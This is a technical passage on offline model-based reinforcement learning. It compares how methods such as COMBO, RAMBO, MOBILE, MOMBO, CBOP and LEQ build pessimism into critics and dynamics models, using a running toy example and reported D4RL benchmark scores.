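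Liu and colleagues estimate the error by training two classifiers to tell imagined transitions from recorded ones. The first takes the state, action and next state as input, and the second takes only the state and action. Each outputs the odds that its input came from the model. By Bayes' rule, dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's gives the ratio of the next state's probability under the learned dynamics to its probability under the real dynamics.

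Suppose the first classifier gives odds of 9 to 1 and the second gives 3 to 1. Their ratio is 3, so the model makes this next state three times as likely as it really is. If both give 9 to 1, the pair is rare in the data, but the ratio is 1, so the predicted outcome looks realistic. ω weights each pair in proportion to its average ratio over several predicted next states.

Suppose half the actions in a policy's rollouts are leaps, with a ratio of 3, and the other half are another untried action that the model predicts correctly, with a ratio of 1. With equal shares of real and imagined data, and λ as the weight in place of β, the penalty is 3λ for leaping and λ for the other action. Under COMBO, the penalty would be 2β for both.

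Liu and colleagues describe their method as free of uncertainty estimation, but its classifiers serve a similar purpose and have a similar weakness. They learn from recorded transitions what real next states look like. For an untried action, they have no real outcome to learn from, so the ratio is an extrapolation, as ensemble disagreement is.

On nine D4RL datasets, DOMAIN averaged 89.2 and COMBO 82.0. DOMAIN's advantage was largest on mixed data, where it scored 90.4 on walker against COMBO's 56.0. On medium hopper data, however, DOMAIN scored 70.3 and COMBO 97.2. Liu and colleagues explain that a narrow dataset leads to narrow imagined data, which the classifiers can hardly distinguish from real data. The averages also aren't strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues chose the weight and rollout length for each dataset from the resulting scores. On medium walker data with λ = 5,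 switching from one-step to five-step rollouts lowered the score from 81.5 to −0.1.

### Starting rollouts from unseen states

COMBO's rollouts are short and start from recorded states, so the agent never trains in more distant states, even where the model is accurate. *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (Modhe, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts at least half of the rollouts from altered states. It moves a recorded state a little in the direction that raises the critic's value fastest, or in the opposite direction. It keeps the new state if the ensemble's disagreement there lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles for recorded states. Lower disagreement suggests that the state is too similar to the data to be useful, and higher disagreement suggests that the model is unreliable there.

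This uses uncertainty estimates again, but only to choose where imagined rollouts start. As Modhe and colleagues note, COMBO's full penalty still applies to the new rollouts, so accurate predictions are penalized as much as false ones. In their main test, the added states lowered the critic's value estimates on the recorded data, and Modhe and colleagues suggest that this extra pessimism may be why the agent improved.

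Modhe and colleagues tuned the method on mixed walker data, where the score rose from 32.1 to 70.9. With the same settings, the score rose on three of the other eleven D4RL datasets and fell on eight. They suspect that the right distance to move a state depends on how far apart the states in a dataset are.

Their baseline also gives reason for caution about COMBO's published results. They used an open-source version of COMBO, which averaged 36.0 on the twelve datasets, compared with the published 66.8. On medium-expert walker data, its standard error over six runs was 68.0. Differences in code or settings may explain the lower average, but it is about the same as MOPO's published average.

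## What is gained by training the model to be a worst case?

COMBO lowers the critic's values and does not alter the dynamics model. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) instead builds the pessimism into the model's parameters. Its method, RAMBO, is a game between the policy and the model. Policy updates raise the policy's return in the model, and model updates lower it while keeping the model consistent with the recorded data. To do well, a policy has to rely on predictions that the data support. Like COMBO, RAMBO needs no estimate of uncertainty.

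### The game and its allowed models

The agent looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over T̂ in M of V(π, T̂),

where V(π, T̂) is the policy's return in the model T̂, which predicts both the next state and the reward. The set M contains every model that satisfies

E_D[TV(T̂_MLE, T̂)²] ≤ ξ.

T̂_MLE is the ordinary model fitted by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), so its parameters make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. TV is the total variation distance, and ξ is a small constant.

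The average covers only the recorded state-action pairs. M therefore puts no limit on predictions for unrecorded pairs, and the worst model can send the agent from them to any state with any reward. For recorded pairs, the model has to stay close to T̂_MLE, but only on average. Suppose ξ is 0.0001 and the record in the four-action example contains only staying. The worst model can then give staying a 1% chance of yielding no reward and leading to a worthless state, which lowers its estimate from 10 to 9.1. If staying makes up only 1% of the record, the worst model can match T̂_MLE on all other recorded pairs and raise that chance to 10%, which lowers the estimate to 4.7.

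With ξ close to zero, the exact solution gives these estimates.

| Action | Evidence in the record | Worst-case estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | many examples | 10 | 10 |
| Leap | none | 0 | 0 |
| Leap, if the fitted model were right | none | 0 | 18 |
| Press, repeatedly | no reward | 0 | 0 |
| Press, repeatedly | a false reward of 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Drift | none | 0 | 4.5 |

The worst-case model predicts that a leap leads to the worst state it can represent, which in this example is one that never gives a reward. It also predicts a reward of 0 for pressing, which corrects an error that MOPO and MOReL leave in place. But this works only if the reward for pressing is missing from the data. If the data contain a false reward of 2, a model that fits them has to predict 2, and the agent presses.

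The exact solution is so cautious that it rejects the leap even when the fitted model is right. RAMBO is probably less cautious in practice because a neural network can't easily change its prediction for one untried action without changing other predictions, and because training stops short of the true worst case.

A designer can also make only the reward model adversarial. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for agents that learn rewards from preferences between pairs of trajectories. The reward model must fit the recorded preferences and, within that constraint, minimises the learned policy's return minus a reference policy's return. Copying the reference policy makes this difference 0 under every reward function, so the best policy's worst-case difference is at least 0. The learned policy is therefore at least as good as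 the reference if the true dynamics and rewards are among the allowed models.

### What the guarantee assumes

If ξ is large enough, M contains the real environment with high probability. The lowest return over M is then no higher than the real return, so the agent doesn't overestimate any policy's return.

RAMBO's second guarantee comes from earlier theoretical work by Uehara and Sun, who proposed the game without a practical algorithm. The guarantee limits how much worse the learned policy can be than any other policy π* to a constant times √C/(1 − γ)² times a statistical error. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio, for any model in the designer's class, of the model's average squared error on the pairs that π* visits to its average squared error on the recorded pairs.

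C can't exceed the largest ratio between how often π* visits a pair and how often the pair appears in the record. If π* spends half its discounted time on a pair that makes up 1% of the record, the ratio for that pair is 50. If π* depends on a missing pair, C can be infinite, which makes the guarantee vacuous. But C can be finite even with missing pairs. For example, if the models in the class are physics simulators that differ only in the robot's mass, recorded movements that reveal the mass also determine the outcomes of untried movements. With flexible neural networks, the recorded movements may not determine those outcomes.

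The guarantee also assumes that the class contains the real dynamics and that the agent solves the game exactly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, report errors in two lemmas that Uehara and Sun used for a closely related algorithm, and prove their own bound. Their bound measures a model's distance from the fitted one by KL divergence, with a limit of ε in place of ξ. With the example's rewards and discount factor, unlimited data and ε = 0.0001, the bound allows a loss of 4 if C = 1 and, if C = 50, a loss of 28, which is more than the whole scale of returns.

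Chen and colleagues also calculate how large ε must be for the set to contain the real environment. For Gaussian models, the required ε is roughly proportional to the number of distinct recorded pairs divided by the number of transitions. This result assumes that every pair is repeated many times. In continuous problems, pairs hardly ever repeat, so the ratio stays near 1 however much data the designer collects. The calculation is therefore little help in choosing ε for a robot.

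### How training finds a bad model

Rigter and colleagues can't search M for its worst member, so they move the model's parameters φ step by step in the direction that lowers the policy's return. The gradient of the return is

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) ∇ log T̂(s′, r | s, a)],

where the expectation covers the states, actions and outcomes that the current policy meets in the current model. The first factor compares one sampled outcome with the average outcome of the same action. Moving against the gradient makes better-than-average outcomes less probable and worse-than-average ones more probable.

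Suppose the model gives leaping a 90% chance of reaching the state worth 20 and a 10% chance of reaching a worthless one. The average value of leaping is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The good outcome, at 18, is 1.8 above this average and the bad one is 16.2 below it, so each update shifts probability from the good outcome to the bad one.

The full loss adds this pressure to the usual training objective:

λV(π, T̂) − E_D[log T̂(s′, r | s, a)].

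The second term keeps the model close to the data, and λ sets the strength of the first. Suppose leaping does reach the state worth 20, and recorded leaps make up a share w of the data. If the model assigns probability p to that state and 1 − p to a worthless one, leaping is worth 18p under the model. The part of the loss that depends on p is 18λp − w log p, which is lowest at p = w/(18λ), or at p = 1 if w/(18λ) is greater than 1.

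| Share of leaps in the record | p with λ = 0.0003 | p with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.011 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small λ, the model predicts common transitions correctly and distorts only the rare and missing ones. With a larger λ, it distorts even well-recorded transitions. (RAMBO's code rescales the values, so the thresholds there are different.)

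Training starts from an ordinary fitted ensemble and runs for 2,000 iterations. Each iteration generates new rollouts of two or five steps, updates the policy and critic 1,000 times with SAC, and updates the five best networks 1,000 times with the loss above. Even with a λ of 0.0003, two million updates can change a prediction substantially if no recorded transition constrains it.

Rigter and colleagues show the effect in a problem with one-dimensional states and actions, where the dataset covers actions from −0.3 to 0.3 and higher actions in that range lead to better states. An ordinary model extrapolates the trend, and the agent picks an action near 1. After 15 iterations of RAMBO, the model still fits the dataset but predicts bad states outside it, and the agent picks 0.3, the best action in the dataset.

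### What the adversarial updates add in tests

RAMBO's scores on the twelve D4RL datasets total 826.2 (an average of 68.9), compared with 694.4 (an average of 57.9) when Rigter and colleagues switched off the adversarial updates. But they reported the best of three settings for each dataset, and one of the three was λ = 0. That setting scored highest on four datasets (random half-cheetah, and random, medium and mixed walker), so RAMBO's reported scores on those four come from agents without any adversarial training.

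Comparing the two settings that both used five-step rollouts gives a clearer picture. The table averages the four datasets for each robot.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Hopper | 44.2 | 72.7 |
| Walker | 58.6 | 42.7 |

The adversarial updates helped greatly on the hopper, made almost no difference on the half-cheetah, and hurt on the walker. Most of the hopper's gain came from the medium data (47.5 to 92.8) and the mixed data (36.7 to 93.5). The total score rose only from 684.2 to 740.1, so much of RAMBO's published advantage depends on choosing the right setting for each dataset.

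Rigter and colleagues also tested a rule for making this choice without trials in the real environment. The rule is to use the setting with the lowest sum of the critic's average value at the end of training and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. The total was 785.5 with this rule.

They also compared RAMBO with COMBO on a one-step problem. The agent chooses an action between −1 and 1, and the recorded data cover four narrow groups of actions with average rewards of 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. Over 20 runs, RAMBO averaged 1.49 and COMBO 1.41. The averages and spreads are what we would expect if one RAMBO run and seven COMBO runs had settled on the second-best group.

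Rigter and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. COMBO lowers the values between the groups from the start, which leaves a separate peak at each group, and a policy that improves in small steps can get stuck on the wrong one. RAMBO's values start too high and fall gradually, so the policy has time to cross the gaps, but RAMBO may need more iterations to find a good policy. A designer could introduce COMBO's penalty gradually, so this advantage doesn't necessarily require an adversarial model.

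### When the model updates go wrong

RAMBO takes V and Q in its gradient from the agent's own critic, so a wrong critic misdirects the model. If the critic gives the same high value to every state the model might predict after a leap, the values give the update no direction. The gradient also compares only outcomes that the model samples. A network that confidently predicts one landing point samples points close to it, so its prediction can get stuck at a local minimum of the critic's values, even if much worse states exist elsewhere.

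The strength of the pessimism is also hard to control. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained RAMBO with five values of λ in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. On half-cheetah medium-expert data, the critic's values hardly differed between λ = 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 they fell without limit, and at 0.1 the gradient exploded. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a tiny λ does almost nothing. That fits the results of Rigter and colleagues on this dataset, who report scores of 92.9 without adversarial updates and 93.7 with them. However, the same λ roughly doubled the score on medium hopper data.

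Qiao and colleagues' method, ROMI, replaces the open-ended downward pressure with a target. For each recorded next state, it samples states within a distance ξ and finds the lowest value the critic gives any of them. It then trains the model to predict a next state with that value. A smaller ξ keeps the target closer to the value of the recorded state, so the designer can limit the pessimism directly.

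Matching values alone could lead the model to predict a different state that happens to have the right value, and later predictions would start from that state. ROMI therefore keeps the usual likelihood loss, and a second network learns how much to weight each recorded transition in that loss. Qiao and colleagues report clearly higher scores than RAMBO's. However, ROMI learns its pessimism at recorded state-action pairs and relies on the network to generalise it to others. Its bound on overestimation includes the error of that generalisation, which a designer can't measure for an action like leaping.

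Chen and colleagues criticise RAMBO for alternating between updating the policy and updating the model. Each update treats the other as fixed, so the two are not guaranteed to converge. Rollouts from earlier versions of the model also stay in the training data for a while after the model has changed. The model updates sample only what the current policy does, so once the policy stops leaping, they stop correcting the model's predictions about leaps. Other updates to the same network could then make leaping look attractive again.

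In Chen and colleagues' version, the policy is the leader and the model is the follower. The policy's gradient includes a term for how the worst model would change when the policy changes. This term requires second derivatives, which they compute using a matrix identity to keep the computation manageable. Their version scored higher than RAMBO on the standard D4RL tasks. Its main advantage over other leading methods appeared when they added noise to the robots' movements, which is consistent with its training against altered dynamics.

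RAMBO also did badly on a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, scoring 67.0 out of a possible 600. In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Rigter suggests the size of the problem as one possible cause. The maze tasks have more than 50 state and action dimensions, compared with about 20 in the other tasks, so training has to make predictions pessimistic for many more untried state-action pairs. Rigter had not tested this explanation.

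### An uncertainty penalty as a softened worst case

Subtracting a penalty and training against a worst-case model look like different forms of pessimism, but Ni and colleagues show that one can approximate the other. They start from a game in which the model may depart from some reference dynamics m₀, but pays α for each unit of KL divergence. For a single state-action pair, the worst model m then solves

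min over m of E_m[V(s′)] + α KL(m ‖ m₀) = −α log E_{m₀}[exp(−V(s′)/α)].

For large α, the right-hand side is close to

E_{m₀}[V(s′)] − Var_{m₀}[V(s′)]/(2α).

This is the expected value of the next state minus a penalty for that value's variance. After discounting, it has the same form as a reward penalty with a weight of γ/(2α). In the derivation, m₀ is the real dynamics, but in practice an ensemble replaces them, so the variance includes the networks' disagreement.

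In the earlier example, four of the five models predict that leaping leads to a state worth 20 and one predicts a state worth 0, so the mean is 16 and the variance is 64.

| α | Softened worst case | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −16 |

As α falls, the softened worst case approaches 0, the worst outcome any of the models predicts, while the penalty keeps growing and soon gives a value lower than any possible return. A mild penalty therefore substitutes well for a mild adversary, but a heavy one can be more pessimistic than the worst case it is supposed to approximate.

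The two approaches still differ when all five models predict the state worth 20. The variance is then zero, so the penalty is too. The softened adversary can't help either, because it can only change the odds of outcomes to which m₀ gives a nonzero probability. But RAMBO can move the prediction to a state that none of the models predicted, because its limit applies only to recorded pairs. MOPO's estimator is also further from this formula than the penalty by Fang and colleagues, which measures the spread in the critic's values for the predicted states.

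Ni and colleagues extend the connection to model-free methods that train the critic only on recorded actions. These methods solve almost exactly the same worst-case problem as MOReL, with every unrecorded state-action pair labelled unknown and sent to HALT.

A designer can also get worst-case behaviour from an ordinary ensemble by changing how the agent samples from it. Rigter describes an algorithm that draws several next states and gives more weight to those with low values. Suppose that of ten sampled outcomes of a leap, eight are worth 20 and two are worth 0. If the agent averages the worst half, it gets 12, so leaping is worth 10.8 and the agent leaps. If it averages the worst fifth, leaping is worth 0. This avoids retraining the model, but the ensemble still has to produce the bad outcome. The agent also becomes averse to gambles whose odds it knows, whereas RAMBO is neutral towards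 chance. Pessimism-modulated dynamics belief (Guo and colleagues, 2022) also samples pessimistically from a model, and Rigter calls it the closest earlier algorithm.

### Using values to make the model more accurate

*VIPO* also uses value estimates to train the model, but does so to correct the model's errors. It estimates the value of the data-collecting policy twice, once from the recorded rewards and next states (V_d) and once from the model's predictions for the same state-action pairs (V_m). The two should agree if the model is accurate and there is enough data, so VIPO adds λ(V_d − V_m)² to the usual likelihood loss.

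The resulting gradient resembles RAMBO's, since it also changes the probability of an outcome according to its value, but the direction of the change depends on the sign of V_d − V_m. Training makes good outcomes more probable when the model undervalues the recorded behaviour and less probable when the model overvalues it.

On held-out data from the twelve D4RL datasets, this reduced the average prediction error from 0.173 to 0.121. More than half of the reduction came from the medium half-cheetah data, where the error fell from 0.550 to 0.193. The improved model raised MOPO's average score from 70.3 to 74.4. It also raised the average score of MOBILE, which penalises disagreement between the models' Bellman targets, from 80.0 to 83.6. The rest of each method stayed the same, so these gains are good evidence that the model was better.

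Uncertainty estimates from VIPO's model were also a more useful indicator of missing data. The experimenters removed between 0% and 100% of the transitions around 1,000 points in the mixed walker data, retrained the models, and measured MOPO's uncertainty estimate at those points. The estimate rose as they removed more data when they used VIPO's training, but hardly changed with ordinary training.

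Both of VIPO's value estimates concern recorded pairs and the policy that collected them. If the data contains no leaps, the estimates can't reveal a false prediction about leaping, which is why VIPO was tested together with the penalties of MOPO and MOBILE.

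## What does a penalty on the value estimate itself add?

MOPO's penalty grows with uncertainty about the next state, even when that uncertainty doesn't affect the return. MOBILE instead measures uncertainty in the Bellman target. The critic learns from this target, so a wrong prediction does harm only if it changes the target. But the penalty relies on the critic's value estimates to determine which predictions matter, and it is meant to protect those same estimates from model errors.

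### Pessimistic value iteration

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) supplies the theory. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it does the following for every state and action.

1. Estimate the Bellman target, which is the reward plus the expected value of the next state.
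2. Subtract Γ(s, a), a bound on the error of that estimate.
3. Clip the result to the range of returns that are still possible.
4. In each state, pick the action with the highest result and use that result as the state's value.

The theorem requires that, with high probability, Γ is at least as large as the error at every state, action and step. The learned policy then falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path in the real environment. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, with discounting, the bound is the expected sum of 2γᵗΓ along that path.

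The proof defines ι as the correct target minus the penalised estimate, both computed from the same next-state values. The unpenalised estimate is off by at most Γ in either direction, so subtracting the penalty Γ from it puts ι between 0 and 2Γ. The learned policy's shortfall is at most the sum of ι along the optimal policy's path minus the sum of ι along the learned policy's path. The second sum can't be negative, so the shortfall is at most 2Γ per step of the optimal path.

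The estimates are also lower bounds on the learned policy's real values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) proves this by induction. If the value estimates for the next states are too low, so are the targets computed from them, and subtracting Γ keeps them low.

Without the penalty, ι can be very negative along the learned policy's path, because the policy picks actions whose targets are too high. Suppose one action has an average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while ten others have an average reward of 0 and appear once each. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten single rewards averages 1.54, so a greedy agent usually picks an action whose average reward is 0. With Γ = 3/√n for n recorded tries, the good action's estimate falls to about 0.7 and the best of the others to about −1.5. The loss is guaranteed to be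 at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and this bound depends only on how often the good action was tried.

Jin and colleagues can compute a valid Γ when the rewards and dynamics are linear in a known list of features. If each state-action pair has its own feature, Γ reduces to β/√(n + 1), where the scale β grows with the number of features and steps. If the record covers the optimal path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. No other method can improve on the general bound by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

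No comparable formula exists for neural networks. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that sharp guarantees still exist only for relatively basic settings. The scale of the penalty also matters in practice. In a toy example in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), the performance of pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to the constant in front of Γ.

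If Γ equalled the exact error of each target, the algorithm would value all four actions in the running example correctly. Leaping has an estimated target of 18 and a correct one of 0, so Γ is 18. Each press has a Γ of 2, which cancels the false reward. Drifting needs no penalty, because the algorithm computes a value for every state, including the one drifting leads to. A deep agent, however, has no access to the exact error, and with short rollouts it doesn't train at every state.

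### MOPO as a loose special case

With a known reward, MOPO's penalty of 18u is a valid Γ whenever u bounds the total variation distance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who introduced MOBILE in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call such penalties loose bounds on the Bellman error.

The bound is loose because the weight of 18 allows for the model predicting the best state when the agent will actually reach the worst one. When the agent stays, the predicted next state is worth about 10, so the model can't overestimate its value by much more than 10. With a model error of 0.01, Γ can therefore be about 0.1 per step instead of 0.18, which lowers the bound on the loss from 3.6 to about 2.

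### Measuring the spread of the targets

MOBILE uses the base procedure with an ensemble of dynamics models. For an imagined state and action, it computes Bellman targets from each model's predictions, measures their spread, and subtracts a multiple of that spread from the target used in training. Fang and colleagues' soft penalty is of this type.

The table compares the two kinds of penalty when two models predict different landing points for a robot. The action gives no immediate reward.

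| Predicted next states | Distance between them | Targets | Standard deviation of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres apart, worth 20 and 20 | 5 | 18 and 18 | 0 |
| 5 metres apart, worth 20 and 0 | 5 | 18 and 0 | 9 |
| 1 centimetre apart, worth 20 and 0 | 0.01 | 18 and 0 | 9 |

A penalty on distance is the same in the first two cases and close to zero in the third, where the robot may be standing at the edge of a drop. The value-based penalty doesn't lower the target for the harmless disagreement, but with a weight of 1 it lowers the average target from 9 to 0 in the other two cases. The designer also no longer has to convert metres into units of reward, but still has to tune the weight.

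The spread has to be estimated from samples. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) argue in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this slows training. MOBILE draws ten next states. Even for a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from ten samples is typically off by almost a quarter, so the penalty on the same action fluctuates between updates.

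Their method, MOMBO, computes the spread without sampling. It starts from the mean and variance of the predicted next state and calculates how each layer of the critic changes them. A linear layer with weights θ turns a mean μ and variance σ² into θᵀμ and (θ²)ᵀσ², where θ² squares each weight. Most critics then apply a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. MOMBO treats this output as a bell curve again and passes it to the next layer. The target is

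r + γμ_Q − βγσ_Q,

where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation at the critic's output.

The whole calculation takes about as much compute as evaluating the critic twice, but it ignores correlations between the units in a layer. Akgül and colleagues show a case in which its mean is similar to that of 10,000 samples but its variance is much smaller. The smaller variance, which they present as greater sharpness, suggests that the approximation understates the uncertainty, because the spread of 10,000 samples is close to the true spread. A larger β can compensate for this.

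MOMBO also depends on the variance it starts with. If that variance comes from a single network, MOMBO, like MOPO's estimator, does not account for disagreement between networks.

On the twelve D4RL datasets, replacing the samples sped up learning but left the final scores almost unchanged. The average score over training was 67.7 for MOBILE and 70.5 for MOMBO. The same happened on datasets that mix random behaviour with a little skilled behaviour, where Akgül and colleagues gave all methods the same penalty weight.

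The MOMBO paper also derives a bound on the loss for both MOMBO and sampling, and MOMBO's is tighter. The proofs assume that the model's predicted distribution is the real one, so the bounds cover only the error from passing that distribution through the critic. The bound for sampling therefore shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, however little the recorded data covers. The agent's whole loss need not shrink with it, because drawing more samples from a wrong model doesn't correct the model.

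### How often the penalty covers the error

Akgül and colleagues tested the theorem's main condition, that the penalty is at least as large as the error in the Bellman target. They ran trained policies in the simulator for ten episodes and checked every tenth transition. The table gives the share of these transitions that met the condition.

| Method | Average over twelve datasets | Lowest | Highest |
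|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| MOBILE | 33% | 3% | 85% |
| MOMBO | 41% | 16% | 74% |

The value-based penalties are at least as large as the error far more often than MOPO's is, but the theorem requires this everywhere. On every dataset, all three penalties were too small on average. MOPO's penalty is therefore a loose bound in theory, but as implemented it is usually too small to bound the error.

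These policies nevertheless scored well, and MOBILE and MOMBO scored about the same even though their coverage differed. A penalty can be too small everywhere and still put the actions in the right order. The test also covers only transitions that the trained policies visit in the simulator, so it leaves out actions, such as leaping, that the agent has already learned to avoid because of the penalty.

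### Two kinds of value uncertainty

Researchers use "value uncertainty" for two different quantities. One is the spread that appears when several dynamics models make predictions and a single critic values them. The other is the spread among several critics that value the same predicted state. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, use both, and their formula separates them. If R is a sampled return and k is the dynamics model that produced it,

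Var(R) = E_k[Var(R | k)] + Var_k(E[R | k]).

The term E_k[Var(R | k)] is the average spread within each model's predictions, which the paper attributes to the critics. The term Var_k(E[R | k]) is the spread between the models' average returns. The table applies this split to the next state's value in the running example and gives both spreads as standard deviations.

| Case | Spread across critics | Spread across models | True value |
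|---|---|---|---|
| Drift; critics give 20 and 4 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Leap; half the models predict a worthless state | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Leap; all models predict the state worth 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the smaller of two critics' values is a common precaution. It helps with drifting, where it gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, but not with leaping. Each critic trains on the same imagined transition, with no reward and a next state worth 20, so each arrives at 0.9 × 20 = 18, and adding more critics doesn't lower the minimum. Only a dynamics model that predicts a different outcome can reveal the error. If all the models make the same mistake, neither the spread of their predictions nor the spread of the critics' values reveals it.

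The literature sometimes confuses disagreement across dynamics models with disagreement across critics. Sun and colleagues define MOBILE's uncertainty as inconsistency between targets under an ensemble of dynamics models. Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, describe the same penalty as the standard deviation of an ensemble of critics. They also built a version of MOBILE with only one critic, for which that standard deviation would always be zero.

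### Weighing the model against the critic

The method by Jeong and colleagues, CBOP, doesn't add imagined transitions to the training data. It trains the critic at recorded state-action pairs and uses the model to improve the targets. From the recorded next state, it continues in the model for h steps and then adds the critic's value:

R_h = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰr_h + γʰ⁺¹Q(s_{h+1}, a_{h+1}).

With h = 0, this is the ordinary target and relies on the critic straight away. A larger h relies more on the model. CBOP computes the mean μ_h and variance σ_h² of the target for every h up to a limit, then averages the means into μ, weighting each by 1/σ_h². The variance of μ is σ² = 1/Σ(1/σ_h²). CBOP then trains the critic towards μ − ψσ, where ψ sets the amount of pessimism.

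Drifting leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a true value of 5. One estimate of this value uses the critics immediately and has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 8. Another follows the accurate model for 20 steps before using the critics. If the critics' standard deviation is also 8 there, discounting reduces it to 0.97, and the estimate's mean is 5.85. The longer estimate gets 99% of the weight. With ψ = 1, the penalized value is about 5.0, so the agent correctly values drifting at 4.5.

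The weights changed during training much as one would hope. On random hopper data, CBOP relied on long rollouts at first, when the critic was new, and on shorter ones as the critic improved. On half-cheetah data, it gave long rollouts more weight when the dynamics model had trained for longer. Jeong and colleagues also tried fixed weights and found that some settings worked well on individual tasks, but that it was hard to choose one for all tasks.

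The weighting alone is not enough. When the critic was trained towards μ instead of the lower bound, the method failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 datasets, and in one example the value estimates grew without limit. With the bound, the estimates were below the real returns at every recorded state sampled from three hopper datasets. Using a low quantile of the sampled returns instead did worse on every task.

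The formula for σ assumes that the targets for different h are independent, but they share their early predictions and use the same critics. Combining eleven equally uncertain targets would reduce σ by a factor of 3.3 even if all of them contained the same error. On leaping, every rollout that continues from the false landing state appears to confirm the estimate.

CBOP handles lasting disagreements between models better than a penalty on single steps, because each of its imagined trajectories follows one model throughout. Suppose one model predicts a reward of 1.1 at every step and another predicts 0.9. Following one model at a time gives returns of 11 and 9, with a standard deviation of 1. Drawing a new model at every step gives a standard deviation of only 0.23, because the errors partly cancel. A penalty equal to the standard deviation of 0.1 at each step adds up to 1, which is right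 if the disagreement lasts but too large otherwise.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also distinguishes between using one model per step and one per episode. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) replaces the penalty on single steps with an objective that treats the dynamics model as a random variable. The aim is for the value function to reflect the long-run effects of not knowing the dynamics.

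### Fitting a low expectile

Park and Lee's method, LEQ, changes how the critic averages its targets instead of adding a separate uncertainty term. An ordinary critic minimises the squared distance to its targets, so it learns their mean. LEQ multiplies the squared distance by 1 − τ when the target is below the current estimate and by τ when it is above, so it learns the τ-expectile of the targets. The τ-expectile equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and moves towards the low targets as τ decreases.

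Suppose again that four of five models predict that leaping leads to a state worth 20 and the fifth predicts a worthless state.

| τ | Expectile of the next state's value | Estimate for leaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 14.4 |
| 0.3 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 |

The agent stays if τ is below about 0.24. An expectile can't fall below the worst sampled outcome, whereas a mean minus a large multiple of the standard deviation can. The critic also needs only one sampled return per update, because the uneven weights take effect over many updates.

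However, the samples mix disagreement between models with the randomness that each model predicts. If leaping really had an 80% chance of success, it would be worth 14.4, and an agent with τ = 0.1 would still refuse to leap. The spread between the models' average targets would be zero in that case.

LEQ applies the expectile only to imagined returns, because recorded transitions don't depend on the model. Each target averages returns over different numbers of steps within a ten-step rollout. The policy update also gives more weight to low returns.

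Park and Lee tested these choices on eight datasets in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The table gives success rates summed over the eight datasets, with a maximum of 800.

| Form of pessimism | One-step returns | Returns averaged over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low expectile | 373.5 | 461.8 |
| MOBILE's penalty | 339.0 | 338.9 |

The expectile had only a slight advantage with one-step returns, small compared with the variation between runs, and a much larger one with the longer returns. Rollouts of 10 steps did better than rollouts of 5 or 15.

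The share of the critic's loss that came from imagined data mattered more than the form of pessimism. Park and Lee's version of MOBILE scored 14.0 when this share was 95% and 213.0 when it was 25%. If a value penalty fails, a designer should therefore check this share before changing the penalty.

In the medium-sized mazes, some states lie close together on opposite sides of a wall, and all the learned models predicted that the robot could walk through it. This is the same error as the leap in the running example, but in a real experiment. Because all the models made the same error, a low expectile of their predictions was as false as the mean, and the agent planned routes through the wall. On the hopper and walker, LEQ's score sometimes dropped to zero during training because the models failed to predict a fall.

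### When the critic sets its own penalty

A value-based penalty depends on the critic it is supposed to correct. Suppose two models predict landing points 5 metres apart. One is a familiar state worth 20. The other is an unfamiliar state worth nothing, but the critic wrongly values it at 20 too. Both targets are 18, so their spread is zero, no penalty applies, and the critic keeps training towards 18. A penalty on the distance between predictions would still apply. Conversely, if the critic exaggerates the difference between two equally good states, the value-based penalty discourages a harmless action.

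The problem is likely to be worst early in training, when a new critic gives similar values to most states. The spread of targets is then small everywhere, so the penalty is weakest when the critic's values are least reliable. The theory by Jin and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires Γ to bound the error in the target for whatever next-state values the algorithm has computed, right or wrong, which a spread of targets isn't guaranteed to do.

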